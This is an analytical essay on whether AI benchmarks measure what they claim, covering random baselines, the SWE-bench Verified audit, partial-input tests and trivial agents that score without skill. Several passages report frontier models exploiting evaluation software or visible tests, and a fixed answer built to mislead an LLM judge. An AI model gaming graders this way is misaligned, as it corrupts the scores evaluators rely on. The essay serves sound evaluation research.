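### Valid and invalid benchmarks both produce a gap

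Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The gap over random is a poor check of whether the benchmark measures moral reasoning, because strong models would probably show the gap even if it didn't. Correcting the spelling is a good check because the result should depend on whether the benchmark measures moral reasoning.

Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation. To keep it simple, call a benchmark valid if its scores mainly reflect the ability its authors name, and invalid if they mainly reflect anything else. (In practice validity is a matter of degree.) Suppose a reader thinks that a new benchmark is as likely to be valid as not. Suppose also that strong models clearly beat random on 99% of valid benchmarks and 95% of invalid ones. These percentages are invented, but they show how the argument works. When the reader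 learns that models beat random on the new benchmark, the probability that it is valid becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51.

The reader has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the benchmark passes a check like the spelling correction, which 80% of valid benchmarks would pass and only 20% of invalid ones. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

The spelling check is much better evidence, even though valid benchmarks fail it more often. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 4 for the spelling check and 1.04 for the gap. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.80 would take 34 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the gap. Running 34 models wouldn't provide them, because a flaw that lets one model beat the random baseline will probably help the others too.

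The 95% figure may be too high. If strong models beat random on only half of invalid benchmarks, a gap would raise the probability to 0.66. For a gap to be as strong evidence as the spelling check, they would have to beat random on no more than about a quarter of invalid benchmarks. So the argument depends on how often strong models beat random on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Nobody appears to have measured this, but the share is probably high, because strong models have many abilities and almost any of them can raise a score above random.

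### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, a paper in the philosophy of statistics, Mayo (2025) judges evidence without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. She requires that the data agree with the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A gap over random agrees with the hypothesis that a benchmark is valid. But it fails the second condition, because on the invented figures an invalid benchmark would show as large a gap 95% of the time.

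On this account, the claim that the model isn't guessing has passed a severe test, because a guesser would almost never get 194 of the 200 dilemmas right. The same score hardly tests the claim that the benchmark measures moral reasoning.

Mayo would not accept a ratio of likelihoods as a general measure of evidence. One of her objections is that researchers often compare a hypothesis with a single rival and ignore the other possibilities. In an example she discusses, the two hypotheses are that 90% of swans are white and that all swans are black. If an observer sees ten swans, three of them white, the first hypothesis has the higher likelihood, because white swans are impossible under the second. But the sample would be about 30,000 times likelier if 30% of swans were white than if 90% were.

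People make the same mistake when they treat guessing as the only alternative to the named ability. A model that reasons about morality is far more likely to score 97% than one that guesses, so anyone who considered only those two possibilities would become almost certain that the model reasons. The calculation that gave 0.51 avoids this mistake because "invalid" covers every alternative, including spelling.

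### Comparing known groups

The comparison with a random agent resembles psychologists' known-groups comparisons, which test groups expected to differ in the construct being measured. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave gave to church members and to people who did not attend. The two groups scored differently, and Cronbach and Meehl add that finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale.

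They expected score and group to match only roughly, and regarded too close a match as a bad sign, because some members and non-members should have similar attitudes. A strong model and a random agent are unlikely to overlap in this way, because the random agent has no abilities. It is therefore neither suspicious nor informative if a benchmark separates them completely.

A known-groups comparison works best when the groups differ in the construct and in little else. *Beyond Static Snapshots*, a study of a critical thinking test, compared people who had taken part in debating competitions with a general sample. The debaters scored 0.74 to 1.66 standard deviations higher on the test's three scales. Both groups could presumably read the passages and follow the instructions, so these skills are unlikely to explain much of the difference, though the debaters may have been better educated or more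 motivated. The study also checked whether the test worked the same way for both groups, and had to allow for two measures that did not. This check isn't possible with a random agent, because its answers don't depend on any ability.

Even comparisons between people can mislead. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, warn medical educators against relying on the gap between experts and novices. They imagine a test of suturing that measures only sterile technique. Experienced physicians would outscore medical students on it, because they are better at both suturing and sterile technique, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing. Of the 417 studies of simulation-based tests in one review, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those reported no other evidence of validity. Cook and Hatala suspect that researchers choose this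 comparison partly because the data are easy to get, which is also one reason random baselines are popular.

Physicians and medical students have most of their abilities in common, but a random agent has none of the abilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time). The model can read, spell, follow instructions, recall facts and recognise the style of an exam question, and any one of these abilities could account for some or all of the gap.

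### Other ways to earn the points

General language skill is the broadest rival explanation for the gap. A model trained on large amounts of text learns which statements tend to go together and which answers sound right. It may give the answer most people would give to a familiar moral dilemma without being able to work out an unfamiliar one. It may also choose an option because of its wording, which researchers can test by hiding the question and showing only the options.

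Following instructions can also earn points on a task that is supposed to measure something else. In the text game where only two of the ten commands work in any room, the instructions might list those two. A model that chose randomly between them, without planning, would win 125 times as often as a random agent choosing among all ten.

On multiple-choice questions, failure to follow instructions can reduce the gap instead, because a model may lose marks for answering in the wrong format, while a guessing program always gives a valid letter.

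Faulty scoring can give a model credit for work it hasn't done. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which frontier models exploited the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban note that these examples come from particular tasks and don't show how common such behaviour is. But a random agent is very unlikely to stumble on such an exploit, so any points a model gains from one widen the gap between its score and the random baseline.

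Finally, contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can widen the gap. A model that has memorised the whole answer key beats random by the widest possible margin. Contamination can also occur without exact copies. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that developers select training examples that closely resemble those in a coding benchmark, which would have an effect similar to memorisation.

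### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents both contamination and faulty scoring in a widely used benchmark. Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified is based on a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue description and the pre-fix code, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change resolves the issue without breaking anything else.

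OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those with obvious faults. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

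They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions for details of how the programmer had written them;
- 26 had tests that were too wide and required features the description did not mention;
- 7 had other faults.

In one problem with a narrow test, the original programmer wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the description never mentions it, so a model could fix the issue and still fail.

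The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, which is not far above the best score at the time. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 struggled with them, so the fault rate among the other 362 may be much lower, but any faults there would reduce the maximum score further.

A model can pass a badly designed test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly specify. While working on the problem, the model wrote that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which is correct.

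To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to recall the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given some away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score, so the audit shows that all three were contaminated but not how much of the 80.9% contamination explains.

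OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting them. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI's page on its own use of the benchmark, also carries the label "Flawed". Comparing scores with a random baseline would not have revealed these problems. For each issue, some of the hidden tests must fail on the original code, so a program that changes nothing scores zero, and one that types at random would do no better. The gap over random grew by six points in the same six months that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark.

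### Gaps on hard and easy benchmarks

When chance is close to zero, as it is for writing code, the gap over random is effectively the score. A model that solves 80.9% of the problems is 80.9 points ahead of random, and its chance-corrected score is also 80.9%. So if a high score doesn't show which ability a benchmark measures, the gap doesn't either.

On multiple-choice benchmarks the gap differs from the score, but it still depends on how easy the questions are for current models. Random guessing gets 25% on a four-option benchmark, so if the best model gets 95%, the gap is 70 points. On a harder four-option benchmark where the same model gets 40%, the gap is 15 points. If a larger gap were better evidence of validity, there would be better evidence that the easier benchmark is valid, whatever the questions were about.

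The widest gaps therefore tend to appear on benchmarks where strong models score close to full marks. This is one form of saturation, in which the top models' scores are so close that the benchmark hardly distinguishes them. Ulurmak and Kurban report a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. They note that a saturated benchmark is not necessarily invalid, but that small differences between scores on it are weaker evidence of differences in capability. The gap over random does not reveal this problem, because it is largest when every model is close to full marks.

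The gap can also change while the benchmark stays the same. Suppose the best models score 27% on a four-option benchmark in its first year and 90% in its third. The questions are the same, so there is no more reason than before to think they measure the ability the benchmark is named for. The models may have acquired that ability, or they may have improved at something else that raises the score. If the benchmark was public throughout, the answers may also have been in their training data.

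### What can be said for the gap

Some authors present the comparison as a minimum check, and it can serve as one. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction finance tasks, includes a run in which an agent does nothing and scores zero on all forty tasks. Another program replays the correct actions and succeeds in all five runs, which shows that the tasks are solvable. These two runs would expose a task that awards points for doing nothing or that nobody can complete. They don't show that the tasks reflect what people in construction finance need to do.

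A failed minimum check can be worth more than a passed one. On the invented figures, strong models fail to beat random on 1% of valid benchmarks and 5% of invalid ones. If they fail on a new benchmark, the probability that it is valid falls from 0.5 to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.17.

Cook and Hatala make the same point about experts and novices, saying that the absence of an expected difference would be powerful evidence against a test. But with AI models, this holds only if there is good reason to think they have the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, because a valid benchmark can be so hard that no current model does better than chance.

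Large gaps are also easier to defend on some tasks. Suppose a model writes correct proofs for difficult, unpublished mathematical problems, and competent mathematicians check them. Spelling and memorised answers would help the model little, and a flawed proof would be hard to pass off as correct. An invalid benchmark would seldom produce high scores under these conditions, so high scores are good evidence of mathematical ability. That evidence comes from the new problems and the careful marking, which rule out most of the rival explanations. The comparison with random rules out only guessing, which was never likely to produce a long, correct proof.

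The gap is most useful when the claim is only about the task. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs less evidence the closer it stays to what was measured. If a model does much better than random at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, it has some skill at sorting those emails. A company that wants to sort similar emails may not care whether that skill counts as "judgment".

Contamination limits even these practical claims. A model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified produced changes that passed the tests for about 400 of the 500 issues. But if it had memorized some of the fixes, it will probably do worse on issues that arose after its training, which are the ones a software team would care about.

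## How much of the gap can be earned without the question or the image?

A partial-input test compares a model's usual score with its score when the tester hides the question, the image or both. The scoring rules stay the same. If the model still does well without a part of the task it ought to need, many of its points did not require that part. This comparison is more useful than one with a random agent, which can't show which of the model's abilities earned its points.

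### Hypothesis-only baselines

The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to do this from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It did far better than always choosing the most frequent label.

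*Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports results for a small model on SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. The model scored 88.3% when it had both sentences and 69.4% when it had only the hypothesis. Chance is 33%, since the three labels are equally common. The model therefore beat chance by 55 points with both sentences and by 36 points with the hypothesis alone.

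The cause was how people had written the data. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write a hypothesis for each label. One premise described a woman talking to two men on a loading dock, and the worker who needed a hypothesis that followed from it wrote that at least three people were there. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that instructions like these lead workers into habits of wording, which a classifier can learn.

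Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, argued that an inference task should at least depend on both sentences. But they allowed that a model could sometimes get the label from general world knowledge, which might fairly count as part of understanding language. So how damaging a high partial-input score is depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

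### Answering from the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer popular multiple-choice benchmarks from the options alone. They used a benchmark's separate training set if it had one. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test set and scored it on the other half.

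| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from options alone | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the model saw neither the questions nor the images.

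MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, which raised the number of options from four to ten and lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%. Yet the model that wasn't given the questions beat chance by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models are easier to spot, though other differences between the two benchmarks may also contribute.

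Some of the MMLU-Pro questions that the small model answered correctly contain obvious cues. In a biology question, the right option lists six parts of a cell and each of the others lists three. In a question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine options end in "J/K" and the right answer is 0, with no unit. A larger model, Gemma3-27B, read the entropy question, calculated 2.88 J/K for the gas alone and chose the nearest option, which was wrong. These examples don't prove that the small model used the cues.

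HellaSwag has a fault much like the spelling mistakes in the imaginary moral reasoning benchmark. Models have to choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. The right endings come from existing texts, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 validation questions. It found language errors in the right ending for 24% of the questions and among the wrong endings for 69%. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the passages or replaced them with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same.

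They also produced GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag filtered to reduce these problems. When shown only the options, models without special training do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But Chandak and colleagues' trained model did better on GoldenSwag, so the filtering left plenty of patterns to learn.

### The repair of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans et al., 2025) explains that the benchmark's creators first intended it for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options could therefore say nearly the same thing, and the right one stood out. This mattered less under the original procedure, which had models rate each answer separately, than when later users showed models all the options at once.

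*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) found that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden. In response, the benchmark's creators released a version with one right and one wrong option, so that neither could be the odd one out. Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83% on this version. Differences in wording may explain part of that score. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones.

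### Working out the hidden question

A model may also do well without the question because it can guess what the question was. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can for the right reason. Balepur and colleagues regard only the first as a harmful shortcut.

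To separate the two, they showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options and asked each model to answer, then to guess the question. They counted a question as having a shortcut if the models answered it correctly but guessed a different question. A language model compared the guessed questions with the real ones, and in a validation sample the best judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the models got 83% right from the options, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. (The match with the 83% from the small trained model is a coincidence.)

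Balepur and colleagues conclude that accuracy from the options alone overstates the problem. They have a good case for tests of knowledge, since a model needs some knowledge to reconstruct a question and answer it. But 6% may be too low. The models guessed the question after choosing an answer, so a good guess doesn't show that they reasoned from it. They may also have remembered the question, since Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. A benchmark meant to test careful reading has a problem either way, because the model never read the question.

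### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose a remedy called answer matching. The model answers the question in its own words, without seeing any options. A second model, which has the reference answer, decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Comparing answers is usually easier than solving the problem, so even a small model can do it.

They tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark on which software can verify the answers. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the software at 0.97. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, and in 85% of its errors the tested model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer unaided. When the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was the grader,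 giving it a reference answer raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.98.

Software can't verify most answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand. They kept only questions that made sense without options and had a single right answer, which left 493 of 800 for MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 for GPQA Diamond. On these questions, the better matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Without the options, scores on the GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested got 60%.

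Some of that drop may not come from shortcuts, because options can also help a model recall an answer or check its working. Answer matching doesn't suit questions with many acceptable answers, and it doesn't distinguish a memorised answer from one the model worked out. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

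### Questions about missing images

Researchers call a partial-input test without the image a blind test. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, this way on six benchmarks. Without images or videos, the models kept 70–80% of their usual scores on average. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from the description.

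Figures like these include the points that a model would get by guessing. If a model scores 60% with images and 50% without them on two-option questions, it keeps 83% of its score, although without images it does no better than chance. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore subtract chance first:

(blind score − chance) / (score with image − chance).

Correcting for guessing revealed a large difference between BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which had seemed equally easy to answer without the images. Before the correction, a small vision model kept 83% of its score on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse when the images were removed. After it, the figures were 27% and 66%. Most of the model's score without images on BLINK came from guessing, while a good part of it on MathVerse came from the text of the questions.

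The instructions also affect a blind score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. Designers who use only the first kind of prompt can therefore overestimate how much their benchmark depends on its images.

Even a very capable model can score low on a visual benchmark without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, reports results for GPT-6 Astra on all 522 tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on every attempt. Many of the passes came on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director.

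### Training on the test set

A blind test shows what a model can already answer without the image. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model could learn to answer without it. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a language model on the text and right answers of four, and tested it on the text of the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every question was tested on a model that had not trained on it.

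VSI-Bench has questions about rooms shown in videos, such as how many chairs there are or how long a table is. Its designers generated most of the questions from templates, and the answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions have the answer 2, and nearly all dishwashers are about 90 centimetres at their longest. Training Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the benchmark's text raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7.

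The method separates benchmarks that look alike in an ordinary blind test:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMStar's designers discarded questions that language models could answer without the image and then reviewed the rest by hand. A low score before training is therefore expected, and the small gain from training suggests that few patterns remain. VSI-Bench does have patterns, but they are specific to the dataset, so a model scores low until it has seen some of the answers and can apply the patterns to the rest.

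Without the images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Training on MMMU's text added little, and Brown and colleagues attribute the score mainly to what the model already knew about the subjects. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only scores of 51.2% for MMMU and 66.7% for AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

A company could raise its model's VSI-Bench score without having the test answers. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7). The benefit of seeing the videos therefore grew by only 1.6 points. The model's lead over random guessing grew by 20.4 points, which could be mistaken for a large advance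 in spatial reasoning.

Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of questions that were easiest to answer from such patterns. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned model scored 32.0 without the videos and 48.7 with them, a difference of 16.7 points, up from 12.4 before pruning. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average. The pruned set has its own weaknesses: the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat the training test on the questions that remained. Pruning hardly changed the difference for models that had already scored low without the videos.

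### Dividing up a score

A partial-input score lets us split a model's result into the points expected from guessing, the extra points available without the hidden part, and the points that depend on the full input. Chizhov and colleagues' HellaSwag results allow this for two 32-billion-parameter models, which chose from the same four options with and without the passage.

Qwen 2.5 scored 92% with the passage and 70% without it. Its 92 points therefore consist of

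25 (chance) + 45 (options alone) + 22 (passage).

Qwen scored 67 points above random guessing, but only 22 of those points depended on reading the passage. OLMo 2 scored 86% with the passage and 50% without it. Random guessing would earn 25 of its 86 points, another 25 didn't require the passage, and the remaining 36 did. OLMo 2 therefore gained more from the passage than Qwen did, although its total score was lower. How a score divides into these parts depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

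The scores have to come from the same questions under the same scoring rule. In Brown and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen2-7B's scores on multiple-choice questions are the average probability it gave to the right option, while GPT-4o's 52.3% is the share of questions it got right, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The scoring rule can also change the direction of a result. Training on MMMU's text lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 0.7 points when measured by probability, but raised it by 5.4 points when measured by the share of right answers.

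### Shortcuts that models ignore and tests that miss them

Qwen earned 45 points from the options without the passage, but when it has the passage, it may earn the same points by reading. Balepur and colleagues found some evidence that models don't depend much on shortcuts. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 73% on questions with shortcuts and 77% on the others. Leaving out the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. However, those questions may have been harder in other ways, which would hide some of the shortcuts' benefit.

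The text-only model that scored 42.7 on VSI-Bench had been trained on the right answers to four fifths of the questions, unlike an ordinary model under test. Brown and colleagues present this score as a warning to benchmark designers and don't claim that other models get that many points from patterns. The experiment with LLaVA-Video-7B is more realistic because that model was trained on separate questions.

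A model may need the image to answer a question even if it learned little from images in training. Ye and colleagues trained a small vision model on geometry problems and tested it with the real diagrams. Training with diagrams raised its score by 23.8 points, and training with plain grey rectangles in their place raised it by 12.5. When the test left out the diagrams, neither version gained more than about four points. Judged by this blind test alone, the improvement would seem to be visual, but the model got about half of it without seeing any diagrams in training.

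A low partial-input score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better model might have scored higher. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, and it learned nothing from MMLU-Pro's options. Qwen3-4B reached 41% using only those options, and a stronger model might do better.

A partial-input test can't detect shortcuts in the part of the input it hides, however good the model is. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an extreme example from SNLI by using every hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replacing each premise with the name of the correct label. A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance on this dataset, but a model also given the premise can score 100% by copying it.

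## Can an agent without the relevant skill beat the random agent?

A classifier trained only on the answer options can beat random guessing without reading the questions. On some interactive benchmarks, an untrained program that does nothing or repeats one action can also score higher than a random agent.

### The best score without the skill

A random agent lacks the skill a benchmark is meant to test, but so do many other agents. Suppose a game has six keys, and a player wins by pressing one particular key ten times in a row. An agent that always presses that key wins every time. The chance that a random agent's next ten presses all hit the key is about 1 in 60 million, so the random baseline would be close to zero. A model that happened to get stuck on the right key would seem to have a large lead over the random baseline.

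To infer the skill from a model's score, we need to know that agents without the skill would score lower. The comparison that matters is therefore with the best of them:

floor = max S(π), over all policies π in U.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, S(π) is its expected score, and U is the set of policies that lack the skill. The floor is the highest S(π) of any policy in U. The random agent belongs to U, so the floor is at least as high as the random baseline and may be much higher.

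For most benchmarks nobody can calculate this maximum, because nobody can list every policy in U. Testing individual policies only gives a lower bound. If an agent that does nothing scores 38%, the floor is at least 38%. If it scores zero, the floor could still be high, because an untested policy might do well.

It also makes sense to exclude from the set U any policy whose designer used the answers to the test questions. A program that stores the answer key has no skill but scores 100% on every benchmark, so including it would make the floor useless. Choosing a separate policy for each task after seeing the results causes a similar problem. On four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly, always answering B scores 25%, but choosing the best letter for each question separately scores 100%.

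*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a benchmark of Atari games, already reported results for an agent called Perturb as well as for a random agent. Perturb repeats one fixed action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. For each game, the paper gives Perturb's score with the best choice of fixed action, which is the maximum over a small part of U.

### An airline agent that does nothing

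The benchmark τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

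The impossible requests explain this result. τ-bench scores a task by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, and sometimes also by checking that the agent's replies contain required text. When the agent should refuse, the correct final state is the same as the initial state, so an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal gets the same credit as one that never reads the request. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks worked this way.

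An agent that chose its actions at random might score lower than one that did nothing, because a single unwanted cancellation would make the database wrong. If so, a random baseline would not have shown how many points an agent could get by doing nothing.

The GPT-4o agent's 35% is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it passed. At one extreme, it could have failed every impossible task and passed 56% of the others (35 out of 62). At the other, all its passes could have been on impossible tasks, which would mean it couldn't do anything that a customer was entitled to. In the first case, it would be far more useful than an agent that does nothing, despite scoring three points lower.

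A second trivial agent did slightly better, scoring 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It replied with the entire contents of the database, so it also passed some tasks where the only check was whether the reply contained a piece of text from the database.

Running each task several times doesn't solve the problem. τ-bench can measure the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. The agent that does nothing behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% however large k is. A model with a 60% chance of passing any task would pass all of four independent attempts on 13% of tasks, so it would score lower than the agent that does nothing.

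In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that doing nothing satisfied 5 of the 115 retail test tasks, or 4.3%, slightly below the 6% in the earlier audit. They also altered a recorded run that had passed with a score of 1. The score fell to 0 when they corrupted a change to the database or made a required answer wrong. The scoring program can therefore detect a wrong action, but it can't distinguish a considered refusal from an empty reply.

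### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity that link an agent's ability to its score. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete its tasks if and only if it has the capability being tested. It has outcome validity if a passing result means that the agent completed the task. SWE-bench Verified lacked outcome validity where its hidden tests rejected correct solutions, because agents that had completed the task were marked as failing.

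The same fault can count against either task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench to illustrate poor task validity, but in their own detailed assessment it passes every task-validity check and fails four outcome-validity checks. If completing a task means leaving the database in the right state, an agent without the capability has completed it, so task validity fails. If it means dealing properly with the customer, the agent has failed but the scoring passes it, so outcome validity fails.

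They turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has one set of checks for each kind of validity and another for how authors report results. They based it on earlier reports of faults, on a review of 17 widely used benchmarks, and on their own experience of building benchmarks. Several checks help to keep the floor low. For example, designers should

- make the correct end state complex enough that trivial changes can't produce it;
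- keep the answers where agents can't reach them;
- stop agents from passing by listing every possible answer;
- report the results of trivial agents.

Reporting a trivial agent asks more of authors than BetterBench does, since its corresponding criterion covers only random performance.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Nine reported no results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, which reported results for a search engine.

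The audit found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, without doing any of the work. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the language model that judged some of the answers accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A", and an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the tasks. Other faults lowered scores. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and reduced one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

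The count of seven benchmarks with task validity flaws doesn't show how serious the flaws are, because a benchmark is counted if it fails a single check. MLE-bench is counted only because its instructions don't give the versions of important tools. τ-bench is not counted, although an agent that did nothing could earn more than a third of its airline points. Zhu and colleagues also chose benchmarks that were popular with AI companies or had won awards, so their results may not hold for benchmarks in general.

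### Empty files and constant answers

A real model can also benefit from rules that reward doing nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a WildClawBench task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. The model read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The benchmark's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the model still received full marks. When Shao and colleagues rescored the task to require a valid submission, the score dropped from 1 to 0.

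The model had not tried to exploit the scoring. This kind of error was uncommon in WildClawBench, though. Shao and colleagues examined 105 runs that already looked suspicious and found faults that affected the score in six, and not all of those faults were of this kind.

Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge can reward answers that have nothing to do with the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that gives the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%. Zheng and colleagues wrote the answer to mislead the judge, so an ordinary fixed reply would not do as well. Random text would lose nearly every comparison, so a random baseline would not have revealed this weakness.

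In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an auditing system that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Results like these show what scores are possible without the skill, but not that other models got their scores the same way. A model can do every task honestly even on a benchmark where an agent without the skill can score 100%. Its score alone wouldn't prove that it did, so someone would have to inspect its work.

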